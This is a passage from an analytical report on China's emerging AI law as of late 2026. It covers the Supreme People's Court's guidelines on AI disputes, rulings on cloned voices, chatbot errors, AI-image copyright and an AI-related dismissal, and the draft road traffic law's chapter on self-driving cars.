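Li Jian, a senior judge of the court, described a similar plan for AI in March 2026. Judges would work case by case and draw rules from individual rulings, according to MLex's *China's top court drafts AI guidance, signals case-by-case approach to disputes* (2026). The guidelines followed within six months and settle only some of the questions that had reached the courts.

### How many AI cases there are

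There appears to be no national count of AI cases. The closest official figure is for disputes over data ownership and transactions. Courts concluded 908 of these in 2025, 25.6% more than in 2024 (Cao, 2026, *China’s supreme court drafts guidelines to tackle AI disputes*).

The figure counts data disputes, whether or not they involve AI, but readers can easily mistake it for the number of AI cases because it tends to appear in articles about AI guidelines. A quarrel between two companies over a customer database would count even if neither company used AI. A lawsuit over a deepfake would probably not count, since it concerns someone's likeness or reputation.

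Data disputes are also a tiny part of the courts' work. Chinese courts concluded 36.2 million trial and enforcement cases in 2025, 8.9% more than in 2024, according to the Supreme People's Court's March 2026 work report. Data disputes grew nearly three times as fast but made up only about one case in 40,000.

The number of AI cases is probably growing quickly too. *Surge in AI-related court cases fuels calls for China to clarify its laws* (Zhang, 2026) describes a surge, and Li Jian said in September that disputes over unfair competition using AI had increased in each of the past two years (央视新闻). Li gave no number, so outsiders can tell that the trend is upward but not how steep it is.

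### Who has to prove fault

Article 3 of the guidelines sets the general rule on liability. Unless a statute provides otherwise, a developer, provider or user has to compensate someone only if it was at fault, and the injured person generally has to prove that. In judging fault, courts should consider:

- how the AI was used, how autonomous and transparent it was, and how much harm it could do;
- what the developer or provider did to prevent harm, and what was technically possible;
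- how far the user could foresee and control the result.

Article 2 also tells judges to take account of the differences between open and closed models, and between general and specialised ones.

In the fraud case, the victim would therefore have to show that the company should have checked how easily someone could remove the model's refusals, but the proof is in the company's files. Article 17 helps a little by requiring judges to guide the parties on what evidence to produce and to bring in technical experts where necessary. The model law from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences would instead have made the company prove that it was not at fault.

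Shen Weixing, who heads an AI law institute at Tsinghua University, defends the court's choice in China Daily's *Legal guidelines 'seat belt' for artificial intelligence use* (2026). Shen argues that requiring fault keeps courts from imposing liability indiscriminately, which would discourage innovation. That is a good reason not to punish a developer who tested a model properly, but the rule also protects a careless one whose victim cannot get the test records.

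One exception to the general rule is that the Civil Code makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products without proof of fault. The guidelines include an article on when this applies to AI products.

### Copied faces and voices

The clearest provisions concern imitation. Under Article 4, anyone who uses AI to turn a person's name or likeness into a recognisable digital figure, and then uses or publishes it without consent, infringes that person's rights unless a statute allows it. The same article covers synthetic voices. Making such a figure or voice say something false that damages a reputation is a separate wrong. Close relatives can sue over an unauthorised digital copy of a dead person. 姜佩杉 (2026) reports in *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* that the drafters added this point after the court's adjudication committee, its highest internal body, reviewed the text.

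Lower courts had already begun deciding AI cases. In April 2024 the Beijing Internet Court ruled on what a Xinhua report carried by Newsgd describes as China's first case on an AI-generated voice. A voice actor surnamed Yin had recorded audiobooks for a media company, which gave the recordings to a software company to use in building a text-to-speech product. Yin later found the voice on sale in an app.

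The Civil Code protects a person's voice by applying its rules on likeness. The court decided that this protection covers a synthetic voice if listeners can recognise whose it is. The media company owned rights in the recordings, but these did not include permission to clone the speaker's voice. The court ordered the media company and the software company to pay 250,000 yuan. The app's operator did not have to pay damages because it had not been at fault.

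Article 4 adopts the test of recognisability but does not specify whose recognition counts. Many people can recognise a film star's voice, while only friends and colleagues may recognise an office worker's. The article also describes a voice used as training data, so if a company hired a mimic and trained its model on the mimic's recordings, the person imitated would have to rely on the more general wording of the Civil Code.

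Many victims care more about speed than damages, so Article 8 explains how to use an injunction that the Civil Code already provides. Si Yanli, of the court's research office, gave the example of someone whose face appears in a fake sexual video. If the victim has evidence and delay would cause harm that is hard to repair, a judge can order the user to stop, and the platform or AI provider to act, without waiting for a trial, according to 刘言 (2026), in *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件*.

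Under Article 5 of the guidelines, someone who uses AI to piece together a stranger's private life from public phone numbers and social media accounts violates that person's privacy. Buyers deceived by a fake celebrity endorsement can claim punitive damages if the deception amounts to fraud, according to Newsgd's *China's top court issues guidelines for AI disputes, targeting deepfakes, price discrimination*.

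### False statements by a chatbot

Article 7 covers generated text that harms someone's reputation, privacy or other personality rights. The injured person notifies the provider, giving preliminary evidence and their real identity. If the provider then fails to take prompt measures, such as stopping the model from generating the content, it is liable for the harm. A user who deliberately induces the model to produce such content is also liable.

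The court borrowed this rule from the Civil Code's provisions on websites that host other people's posts. Zhou Jiahai, head of the court's research office, told reporters that it would be unreasonable to require providers to screen output in advance, because they cannot predict every prompt or check so much output.

The comparison with a website is imperfect. A website can delete a defamatory post, while a chatbot may write the same accusation in new words for the next user. The person accused may also never learn what the chatbot tells other users, and so be unable to send a notice.

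The rule also fits awkwardly with the regulators' approach. The 2023 measures on generative AI hold a provider responsible as a content producer, and the synthetic media rules require it to review what its system produces. A provider could therefore break its duties to the regulators and still owe the injured person nothing until it receives a notice. A judge might treat the breach as evidence of fault, but Article 7 does not require this.

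According to 姜佩杉, the adjudication committee would not rule out using another article of the Civil Code, which requires a provider that knows or should know of an obvious infringement to act without waiting for a notice. The drafters did not give this rule its own article in the guidelines, so claimants will have to persuade judges to apply it.

A case brought by a user surnamed Liang raised a different question, whether a company has to keep a promise its chatbot made. On 29 June 2025, Liang asked a general-purpose chatbot about applying to a university, and it described a campus incorrectly. When Liang objected, the chatbot still said the campus existed and offered 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. After Liang supplied the university's admissions information, the chatbot said it had made a mistake and suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued for 9,999 yuan (浙江法治报, 2026).

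The court refused to enforce the chatbot's promise because only a person or an organisation can make a legally binding declaration. It also did not accept that the chatbot had acted as the company's agent or messenger. On the false information, the company argued that it had taken reasonable care and that Liang had suffered no actual loss, and it won the case.

The result seems right for a general chatbot that generates an absurd, made-up offer. It would be harder to defend if an airline used a chatbot to handle refunds on its website and the chatbot promised a customer a refund, because the airline would have chosen to deal with customers through the software and the customer would have good reason to believe it. The ruling also gives little guidance on a student who misses a real deadline because of a chatbot's mistake, since that student could show a loss.

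In another widely discussed case, which 姜佩杉 mentions without details, a court held a provider liable after its AI falsely accused someone of a crime. The two opposite results may well be consistent, since the Civil Code protects people's reputations from false accusations but gives no one a general right to accurate information about university campuses.

### Copyright in AI images and training data

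The Beijing Internet Court put *Li v. Liu* first in its collection *涉人工智能典型案例* (2025). In February 2023 Li used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make a photograph-like portrait of a young woman at dusk and posted it online. A week after Li made the picture, Liu used it to illustrate an article, with Li's watermark cropped out. Li sued for an apology and compensation.

Copyright protects a work only if it is original and results from intellectual effort, and the judges found that Li's picture met both conditions. Li had chosen the model, written prompts describing what to include and what to avoid, set the parameters and adjusted the result. A demonstration in court showed that changing a single prompt or parameter produced a different picture. The Copyright Law recognises only people and organisations as authors, so the court treated Li, rather than the software, as the author. It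 ordered Liu to apologise and pay 500 yuan.

The court did not say how much effort is enough. Someone who types "a sunset" and accepts the first picture has made far fewer choices than Li. In 2025 a court in Zhangjiagang, in Jiangsu province, refused copyright protection for a designer's AI pictures of a butterfly-shaped chair because the designer could not show enough original choices in making them. Differences in the claimants' evidence could explain the two rulings, but a designer would still find it hard to predict the outcome of a case.

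The Supreme People's Court's guidelines leave open whether AI output can have copyright and how to treat a developer who trains a model on other people's works without permission. Li Jian said that opinions on both questions differed widely during drafting. The court plans to guide judges through selected cases and answers to their queries until it has enough experience to write a rule.

Under Article 6, a developer may generally train on personal information that people have lawfully made public, within a reasonable scope, unless they have clearly refused. The developer needs a person's consent if the training would significantly affect their interests. People who don't know that a developer is using their old blog can hardly refuse, so the right to refuse may protect few people.

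Developers have no comparable assurance about novels. 叶, 赵 and 陆 (2026), lawyers at Han Kun, warn that loading, analysing and storing protected works during training may well infringe the right of reproduction. They add that large-scale scraping of a platform's data could count as unfair competition if the result substantially replaces the platform's service.

Article 12 covers cases where a model's output copies an existing work. The copyright owner must first show that the AI produced the content and that the content is substantially similar to the work. A developer who denies infringement must then produce evidence about its training data, the training process and how the model operates. This helps the novelist in the earlier example more than Article 3 helps the fraud victim.

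Judges divide responsibility by considering each party's control and duty of care, including who supplied the training data, what precautions each took and who profited. These factors resemble the three questions Zeng Lin proposed. A user who knew or should have known of the original work is also liable, unless an exception such as fair use applies.

### A worker replaced by AI

The Supreme People's Court's outline of the 24 articles does not include employment, so judges have to rely on labour law and earlier rulings. A financial technology company in Hangzhou employed a man surnamed Zhou to check the accuracy of AI models' answers. The company told him that AI could do the job and offered him a lower position with less pay. When he refused, the company dismissed him.

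The Labour Contract Law allows an employer to end a contract if the circumstances it was based on have changed so much that neither side can perform it, and the two cannot agree on new terms. The Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court ruled against the company, deciding that replacing Zhou to save money was not such a change. It reasoned that a business may not pass the costs and risks of new technology on to its employees.

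The court called its judgment an example for future cases, but a court in another province does not have to follow it. The judgment also concerns only one dismissal on one legal ground. The Labour Contract Law allows larger layoffs after a "major technological innovation" if the company has changed its workers' contracts and still has too many staff. A company that replaced a whole department might rely on that provision, and Zhou's case does not settle whether it could. The ruling would not help someone whose fixed-term contract expires or someone a company never hires.

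### From litigation to legislation

Experts told Zhang, the reporter who described the surge, that the lack of a unified legal framework was making AI cases harder to deal with. The number of cases is poor evidence for this, because lawsuits would increase as more people used AI even if the law were perfectly clear. An AI law could increase them further, for example by creating a right to an explanation that people could sue to enforce.

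The questions that courts disagree on, or have no power to answer, are a better guide to whether the law is adequate than the number of lawsuits. A low number would not show that the law was adequate, because people rarely sue over a few hundred yuan, and someone who cannot get a developer's records may decide that a lawsuit is hopeless.

| Question | Position by early December 2026 | What could settle it |
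|---|---|---|
| Is "the AI made it" a defence? | No | Already settled |
| May someone clone a recognisable face or voice without consent? | Generally not | Settled in principle; judges decide what is recognisable |
| When must a provider pay for false output? | After ignoring a notice; less clear before one | More rulings or a judicial interpretation |
| Can an AI image have copyright? | Courts have reached different results | A judicial interpretation or an amended Copyright Law |
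| May developers train on protected works without permission? | The Supreme People's Court has left it open | An amended Copyright Law or a State Council regulation |
| May a company replace workers with AI? | One court rejected one legal ground | National guidance or amended labour law |
| Should developers pay without proof of fault? | Only where a statute already provides for it | A new law |

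Deepfakes, which Si Yanli said had drawn the strongest public reaction, are a weak argument for an AI law because judges already have a rule and a remedy for them. A victim's main difficulty is likely to be finding the person responsible, and a new law would not necessarily make that easier.

Training data is a more serious problem. Wang Hongyu's 2024 proposal relied on the courts to deal with it first, but the Supreme People's Court has studied the question and declined to answer it. Meanwhile, two courts could treat the same dataset differently, and a developer could not safely rely on either ruling.

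The Civil Code reserves liability without fault for cases that a statute specifies, so judges cannot extend it to AI developers, however many fraud victims sue. Judges also cannot set up a system of tests that every developer has to pass before release.

Officials do not appear to regard the guidelines as a substitute for legislation. The Supreme People's Court presented its plan for rules on deciding cases at the same May press conference where Wu Zeng promised comprehensive legislation, according to MLex's *China's justice ministry, top court step up AI legislative push* (2026). The guidelines could still take some pressure off the ministry, because they give courts an answer to the disputes that anger the public most. The remaining disputes mainly concern copyright, employment and liability. The legislature could address each by amending an existing statute, so the lawsuits support the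 case for new legislation more than the case for a single AI law.

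## Rules for drones and self-driving cars

China is already amending an existing law to cover one use of AI. On 25 August 2026 He Rong presented a revised Road Traffic Safety Law, with a new chapter on self-driving cars, to the NPC Standing Committee. In March the minister had promised this revision, new regulations on airspace management, and research on legislation for AI and the low-altitude economy, all in the same sentence. Progress on the other items helps explain why the AI law has been slow.

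### Why drones need legal rules

The low-altitude economy covers businesses that operate below 1,000 metres, whatever technology they use. Xinhua's *China moves to boost low-altitude economy through legislation* (2025) reports a projected market of 1.5 trillion yuan in 2025.

These aircraft fly low and slowly and come in many types, so procedures for dividing airspace and approving flights do not suit them well. A delivery company may want to make hundreds of short flights a day and cannot wait for a separate approval each time. But uncontrolled flights can endanger larger aircraft and people on the ground. 师钰然's commentary *新修订民航法给低空经济插上翅膀* mentions an unauthorised drone that delayed passenger flights and another that fell out of control at a tourist site. It was also unclear what the authorities could lawfully do to stop such a drone.

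For safety certification, the aviation authority examines an aircraft's design and issues a type certificate if it is safe. By 师钰然's count, 19 civil models of electric or hybrid vertical-takeoff aircraft had certificates around the turn of the year. One of the newest was a drone in the 150-kilogram class.

The Civil Code already makes the operator of a civil aircraft pay for harm without proof of fault, unless the victim caused the harm on purpose. But a delivery drone's operator can be harder to identify than an airliner's. The shop, the delivery platform, the company controlling the flight and the software developer may be four different businesses, and the victim may have only a piece of wreckage as evidence. Rules on identification and insurance would help victims at least as much as a new principle of liability.

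### What the Civil Aviation Law changed

The Standing Committee adopted a revised Civil Aviation Law on 27 December 2025, and the revised law took effect on 1 July 2026. It has 16 chapters and 262 articles. The original law dates from 1995. CTILS's *China's Civil Aviation Law Revisions for Low-Altitude Economy* (2026) describes the latest revision as more systematic than the earlier ones.

The law now includes the low-altitude economy and has a separate chapter on promoting aviation. Officials who divide up airspace must consider civil aviation, national defence, the needs of the low-altitude economy and the public interest. They must also mark out drone control zones around airports, with equipment to detect and stop intruders. The law also places duties on organisations that design, produce, import or maintain civil drones, according to Xinhua's *China adopts revised Civil Aviation Law*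 (2025). China Daily's *Amended statute focuses on drone safety* (2025) presents the revised law mainly as tighter oversight.

Under the airspace provision, officials must consider a delivery company's needs among other factors, but the company has no right to any route. When the bill was at its second reading in June 2025, Zhu Keli of the China Institute of New Economy expected it to shorten approval times. The law has been in force for only five months, which is too short to judge whether it has.

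### Airspace regulations and a separate low-altitude law

The airspace management regulations would have to turn that general duty into specific rules on which flights need approval at which heights, how quickly the authorities must respond, and who gives way when the military needs the same space. The regulations do not appear to have been issued by early December 2026, nine months after the minister promised to formulate them.

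Airspace authorities can make some changes without new legislation. On 18 March, six days after He Rong's interview, the office of the central air traffic management committee announced new measures on temporary air routes, to take effect in September. Xinhua's *China revises temporary air route management measures* (2026) reports that these routes would have the same functions as fixed ones and would normally be open, with advance notice of changes, so users would no longer have to apply. The measures shorten journeys for aircraft that follow routes, but are of little use to drones delivering food within a city.

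Separate legislation on the low-altitude economy has made no more visible progress than the AI law. On 27 May Vice Minister Wu Zeng said the government would speed up research and progress on both, 环球网 reported. No separate bill appears to have been published since.

There may now be less need for a separate statute on drones. Gao Guozhu of Beihang Law School called in June 2025 for more laws, regulations and rules on the sector, but that was before the legislature passed the Civil Aviation Law. The State Council had also made interim regulations on drone flights. Officials could reasonably conclude that the remaining questions belong in the airspace regulations and in technical standards, and that another statute would mostly repeat the aviation law.

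### Getting a self-driving car onto the road

The Road Traffic Safety Law took effect in 2004, and the legislature has amended individual provisions three times, most recently in 2021. Government agencies consulted the public on broader revisions in 2015 and 2021, according to NPC Observer, and the 2021 draft contained one new provision on vehicles with automated driving. The 2026 draft, *中华人民共和国道路交通安全法（修订草案）*, has 170 articles, nine of them in a chapter on self-driving cars. If the legislature passes it, it will be the first national law to address the technology, according to Sixth Tone's *China Moves to Address Self-Driving Cars in National Law*.

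The draft defines a self-driving car as one that continuously performs the whole task of driving in place of a driver, within the conditions it was designed for, such as certain roads, speeds or weather. A driver-assistance function performs only part of the task. A car that has only driver assistance, or whose self-driving function is switched off, is still subject to the ordinary rules, and its driver is still responsible.

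Most of the "smart" cars on Chinese roads count as ordinary vehicles under this distinction. Xinhua's *China enhances legal framework for autonomous vehicles in draft road safety law* (2026) cites industry ministry figures showing that combined driver assistance, known as Level 2, had reached 70.5% of passenger vehicles in 2026. The first cars at Level 3, which drive themselves under limited conditions, were operating only in designated areas. Test vehicles had covered more than 220 million kilometres, and over 57,000 kilometres of road were open to them.

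To sell a self-driving model, a manufacturer or importer would need the usual production approval or import licence, and the model would first have to pass a test by a qualified testing body of whether it obeys the traffic rules. Each car would then have to be registered with the traffic police before its owner could switch on the self-driving function. The manufacturer would have to make sure that the function cannot start outside its design conditions.

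How strict these rules are depends on the test, which the draft leaves to the Ministry of Public Security and other departments to design. A test with 50 situations on a closed track would satisfy the article, as would one with thousands on public roads. The draft would fine a testing body 50,000 to 200,000 yuan for faking results. Anyone who alters the self-driving function of a registered car without permission would lose any profit from it and pay a fine.

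Officials could also intervene later. The Ministry of Public Security would organise risk assessments with other departments, and the authorities could suspend or ban a system that proved dangerous and order a recall. Recalls are practical for cars because the manufacturer can usually find the owners and replace the software, neither of which the publisher of an open-weight model can do.

*道路交通安全法修订草案提请审议* (蒲晓磊, 2026) lists four ideas that guided the bill's drafters. The first repeats the minister's March formula of coordinating development and security, which here means balancing road safety against the growth of the self-driving and electric bicycle industries. The formula has some concrete meaning in this bill, because companies get a lawful way to put driverless cars on ordinary roads and in return accept a test beforehand and a possible ban afterwards.

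The bill would also require platforms that use algorithms to dispatch couriers to take account of speed limits, road conditions and weather, and would bar them from using the algorithms to push couriers into breaking traffic law. The 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms already protect couriers, but the bill would put this duty in a statute. The draft has no fine specifically for platforms that ignore the duty.

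### Data and advertising

Self-driving cars record their surroundings, including people who never agreed to it. The draft's data rules mostly require manufacturers to obey existing laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. The draft would make manufacturers responsible for the security of the car's network and data as well as its safety on the road. Importers would have to appoint a capable organisation in China to carry out these duties.

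The main addition is a duty to give data to the traffic police for vehicle registration, traffic management and the investigation of violations and crashes. Without this data, the police could hardly tell whether a person or the software was driving. But "traffic management" is a broad purpose, and the article sets no limit on how long anyone may keep the data. Under other articles, the police must keep personal information confidential, and officers who use it for unrelated purposes face punishment.

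The ban on exaggerated advertising addresses the danger of drivers trusting an assistance system too much. Zheng Zhifeng, the law professor who expects an AI law to leave many gaps, says some drivers do this and fail to take over in an emergency, which causes serious accidents. He expects the revision to help prevent false or inflated claims, according to 刘言's *为自动驾驶划定安全红线* (2026). Manufacturers and importers of self-driving cars would have to train owners, supply clear manuals and truthfully describe the conditions under which the self-driving function works. Their advertising could not claim that it works outside those conditions.

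As worded, however, the ban applies to companies that make or import self-driving cars, while the drivers Zheng worries about are using driver assistance. A company that sold only Level 2 cars and hinted that the cars could drive themselves might argue that the article did not apply to it. General advertising and consumer law would still apply. The drafters could close the gap by adding driver-assistance functions to the article. The bill also sets no fine for breaking the ban, so officials would need to find a penalty in another law.

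### A driverless car runs a red light

Suppose a registered driverless taxi runs a red light with its self-driving function on and hits a pedestrian crossing on green. A camera photographs the car. A passenger is asleep in the back, and the taxi company that owns the car has maintained it properly.

The police treat running the red light as a traffic violation. The manufacturer, or the importer of a foreign car, is responsible for it, not the passenger or the taxi company. If the manufacturer believes that the violation was unrelated to the self-driving function, it must prove this, for instance by showing that someone had tampered with the system. If a police officer had waved the car through, there would be no violation, because an officer's directions override the lights.

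The manufacturer's penalty is less clear. The draft's general penalty for breaking the rules of the road is a warning or a fine of 50 to 200 yuan, rising to 500 in serious cases. It applies to drivers, owners and managers of vehicles, with no mention of manufacturers. The Ministry of Public Security is to write the procedure for violations by self-driving cars, but a ministry cannot set a higher fine than the law does for the same conduct. Human drivers who keep running red lights also collect penalty points and must eventually retake the driving test, but a company doesn't face these penalties because it has no driving licence.

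The power to suspend a dangerous system might make a car company rewrite its software, whereas a fine of 200 yuan will not. If 10,000 cars have the same fault, one photograph could lead to an order that takes all of them off the road.

Compensation for the pedestrian is a separate matter. If the injuries cost the pedestrian 500,000 yuan and the car's compulsory insurance covers 200,000, the draft does not settle who owes the remaining 300,000. The State Council has yet to write the insurance rules for self-driving cars, so the actual coverage may differ.

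The general article on compensation requires the "motor vehicle side" to pay the rest if the pedestrian was not at fault, but limits that side's share to 10% if it was not at fault either. These rules seldom conflict when a human is driving, since a driver who hits a blameless pedestrian has usually done something wrong. Here neither the passenger nor the taxi company made a mistake. If the court treated the taxi company as the motor vehicle side and looked only at its own conduct, the company might owe as little as 30,000 yuan. If the court counted the software's error as that side's fault, the company would owe the full 300,000.

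The pedestrian could also sue the manufacturer. Another article confirms that producers and sellers must pay for accidents caused by defective vehicles, and a car that drives through a red light in good weather is very probably defective. The pedestrian would have better evidence than most people harmed by AI, because the police can obtain the car's data and must give those involved in the accident a report on its causes. Proving a defect in driving software could still take a long time and require expensive experts.

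Headlines about the bill can obscure this distinction. Caixin's *China Aims to Clarify Liability for Autonomous Cars* (2026) is about responsibility for traffic violations, which the draft does clarify. Zheng argues that liability rules based on a driver, manual driving and driver fault need to change when a system drives the car. The drafters made that change for the 200 yuan fine but not for the 300,000 yuan.

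They still have time to do so. The legislature published the draft on 28 August for 30 days of public comment (任国勇, 2026, *道交法修订草案征求意见已公布*). NPC Observer expects three readings, and the second does not appear to have taken place by early December. If the bill took ten months from its first reading, as the Personal Information Protection Law did, it would pass around June 2027. The draft leaves its effective date blank.

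### Comparison with the AI law

| Subject | Promise in March 2026 | Main existing statute | Position by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road traffic | Revise the law | Road Traffic Safety Law | First reading held |
| Airspace management | Formulate regulations | Civil Aviation Law | Apparently not issued |
| Low-altitude economy | Accelerate research | Civil Aviation Law | No separate bill published, it seems |
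| AI in general | Accelerate research | None; one article in the Cybersecurity Law | No official draft published |

The traffic bill had advantages that an AI law would lack. It could define a self-driving car by what it does on the road, while a definition of AI may easily include a route planner. It amended an existing statute that had working rules on registration, insurance and accidents. The Ministry of Public Security was already in charge of road traffic. Other departments have a role too, but the draft gives each a clear job. One approves vehicle models, and the police register cars and handle violations.

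The work was still slow despite these advantages. Eleven years passed between the 2015 consultation and the first reading, and the bill missed its place in the State Council's 2025 plan. If an AI law took as long from the government's first listing in 2023, it would reach the legislature in 2034. Some of the delay was useful, since one provision on automated driving grew into a chapter while the cars improved. That gives some support to those who would delay an AI law, although the wait also harmed drivers who trusted their assistance systems too much.

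The low-altitude economy is evidence against the idea that a clear definition speeds up legislation. A limit of 1,000 metres is much clearer than any definition of AI, yet separate legislation was still at the research stage in May. Perhaps the Civil Aviation Law had already dealt with the most urgent problems, or perhaps civil aviation and defence officials could not easily agree on who controls the airspace. The second explanation would be a worse sign for an AI law, which also has to divide powers among several agencies.

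The comparison with self-driving cars has a more basic weakness. A testing body can check whether a car obeys the traffic rules because legislators wrote those rules long ago for human drivers. No comparable rules exist for a chatbot that gives advice on medicine, debt and divorce. Before anyone could test it in the same way, lawmakers or regulators would have to decide what it should do in each of those conversations, even if they amended an old statute.
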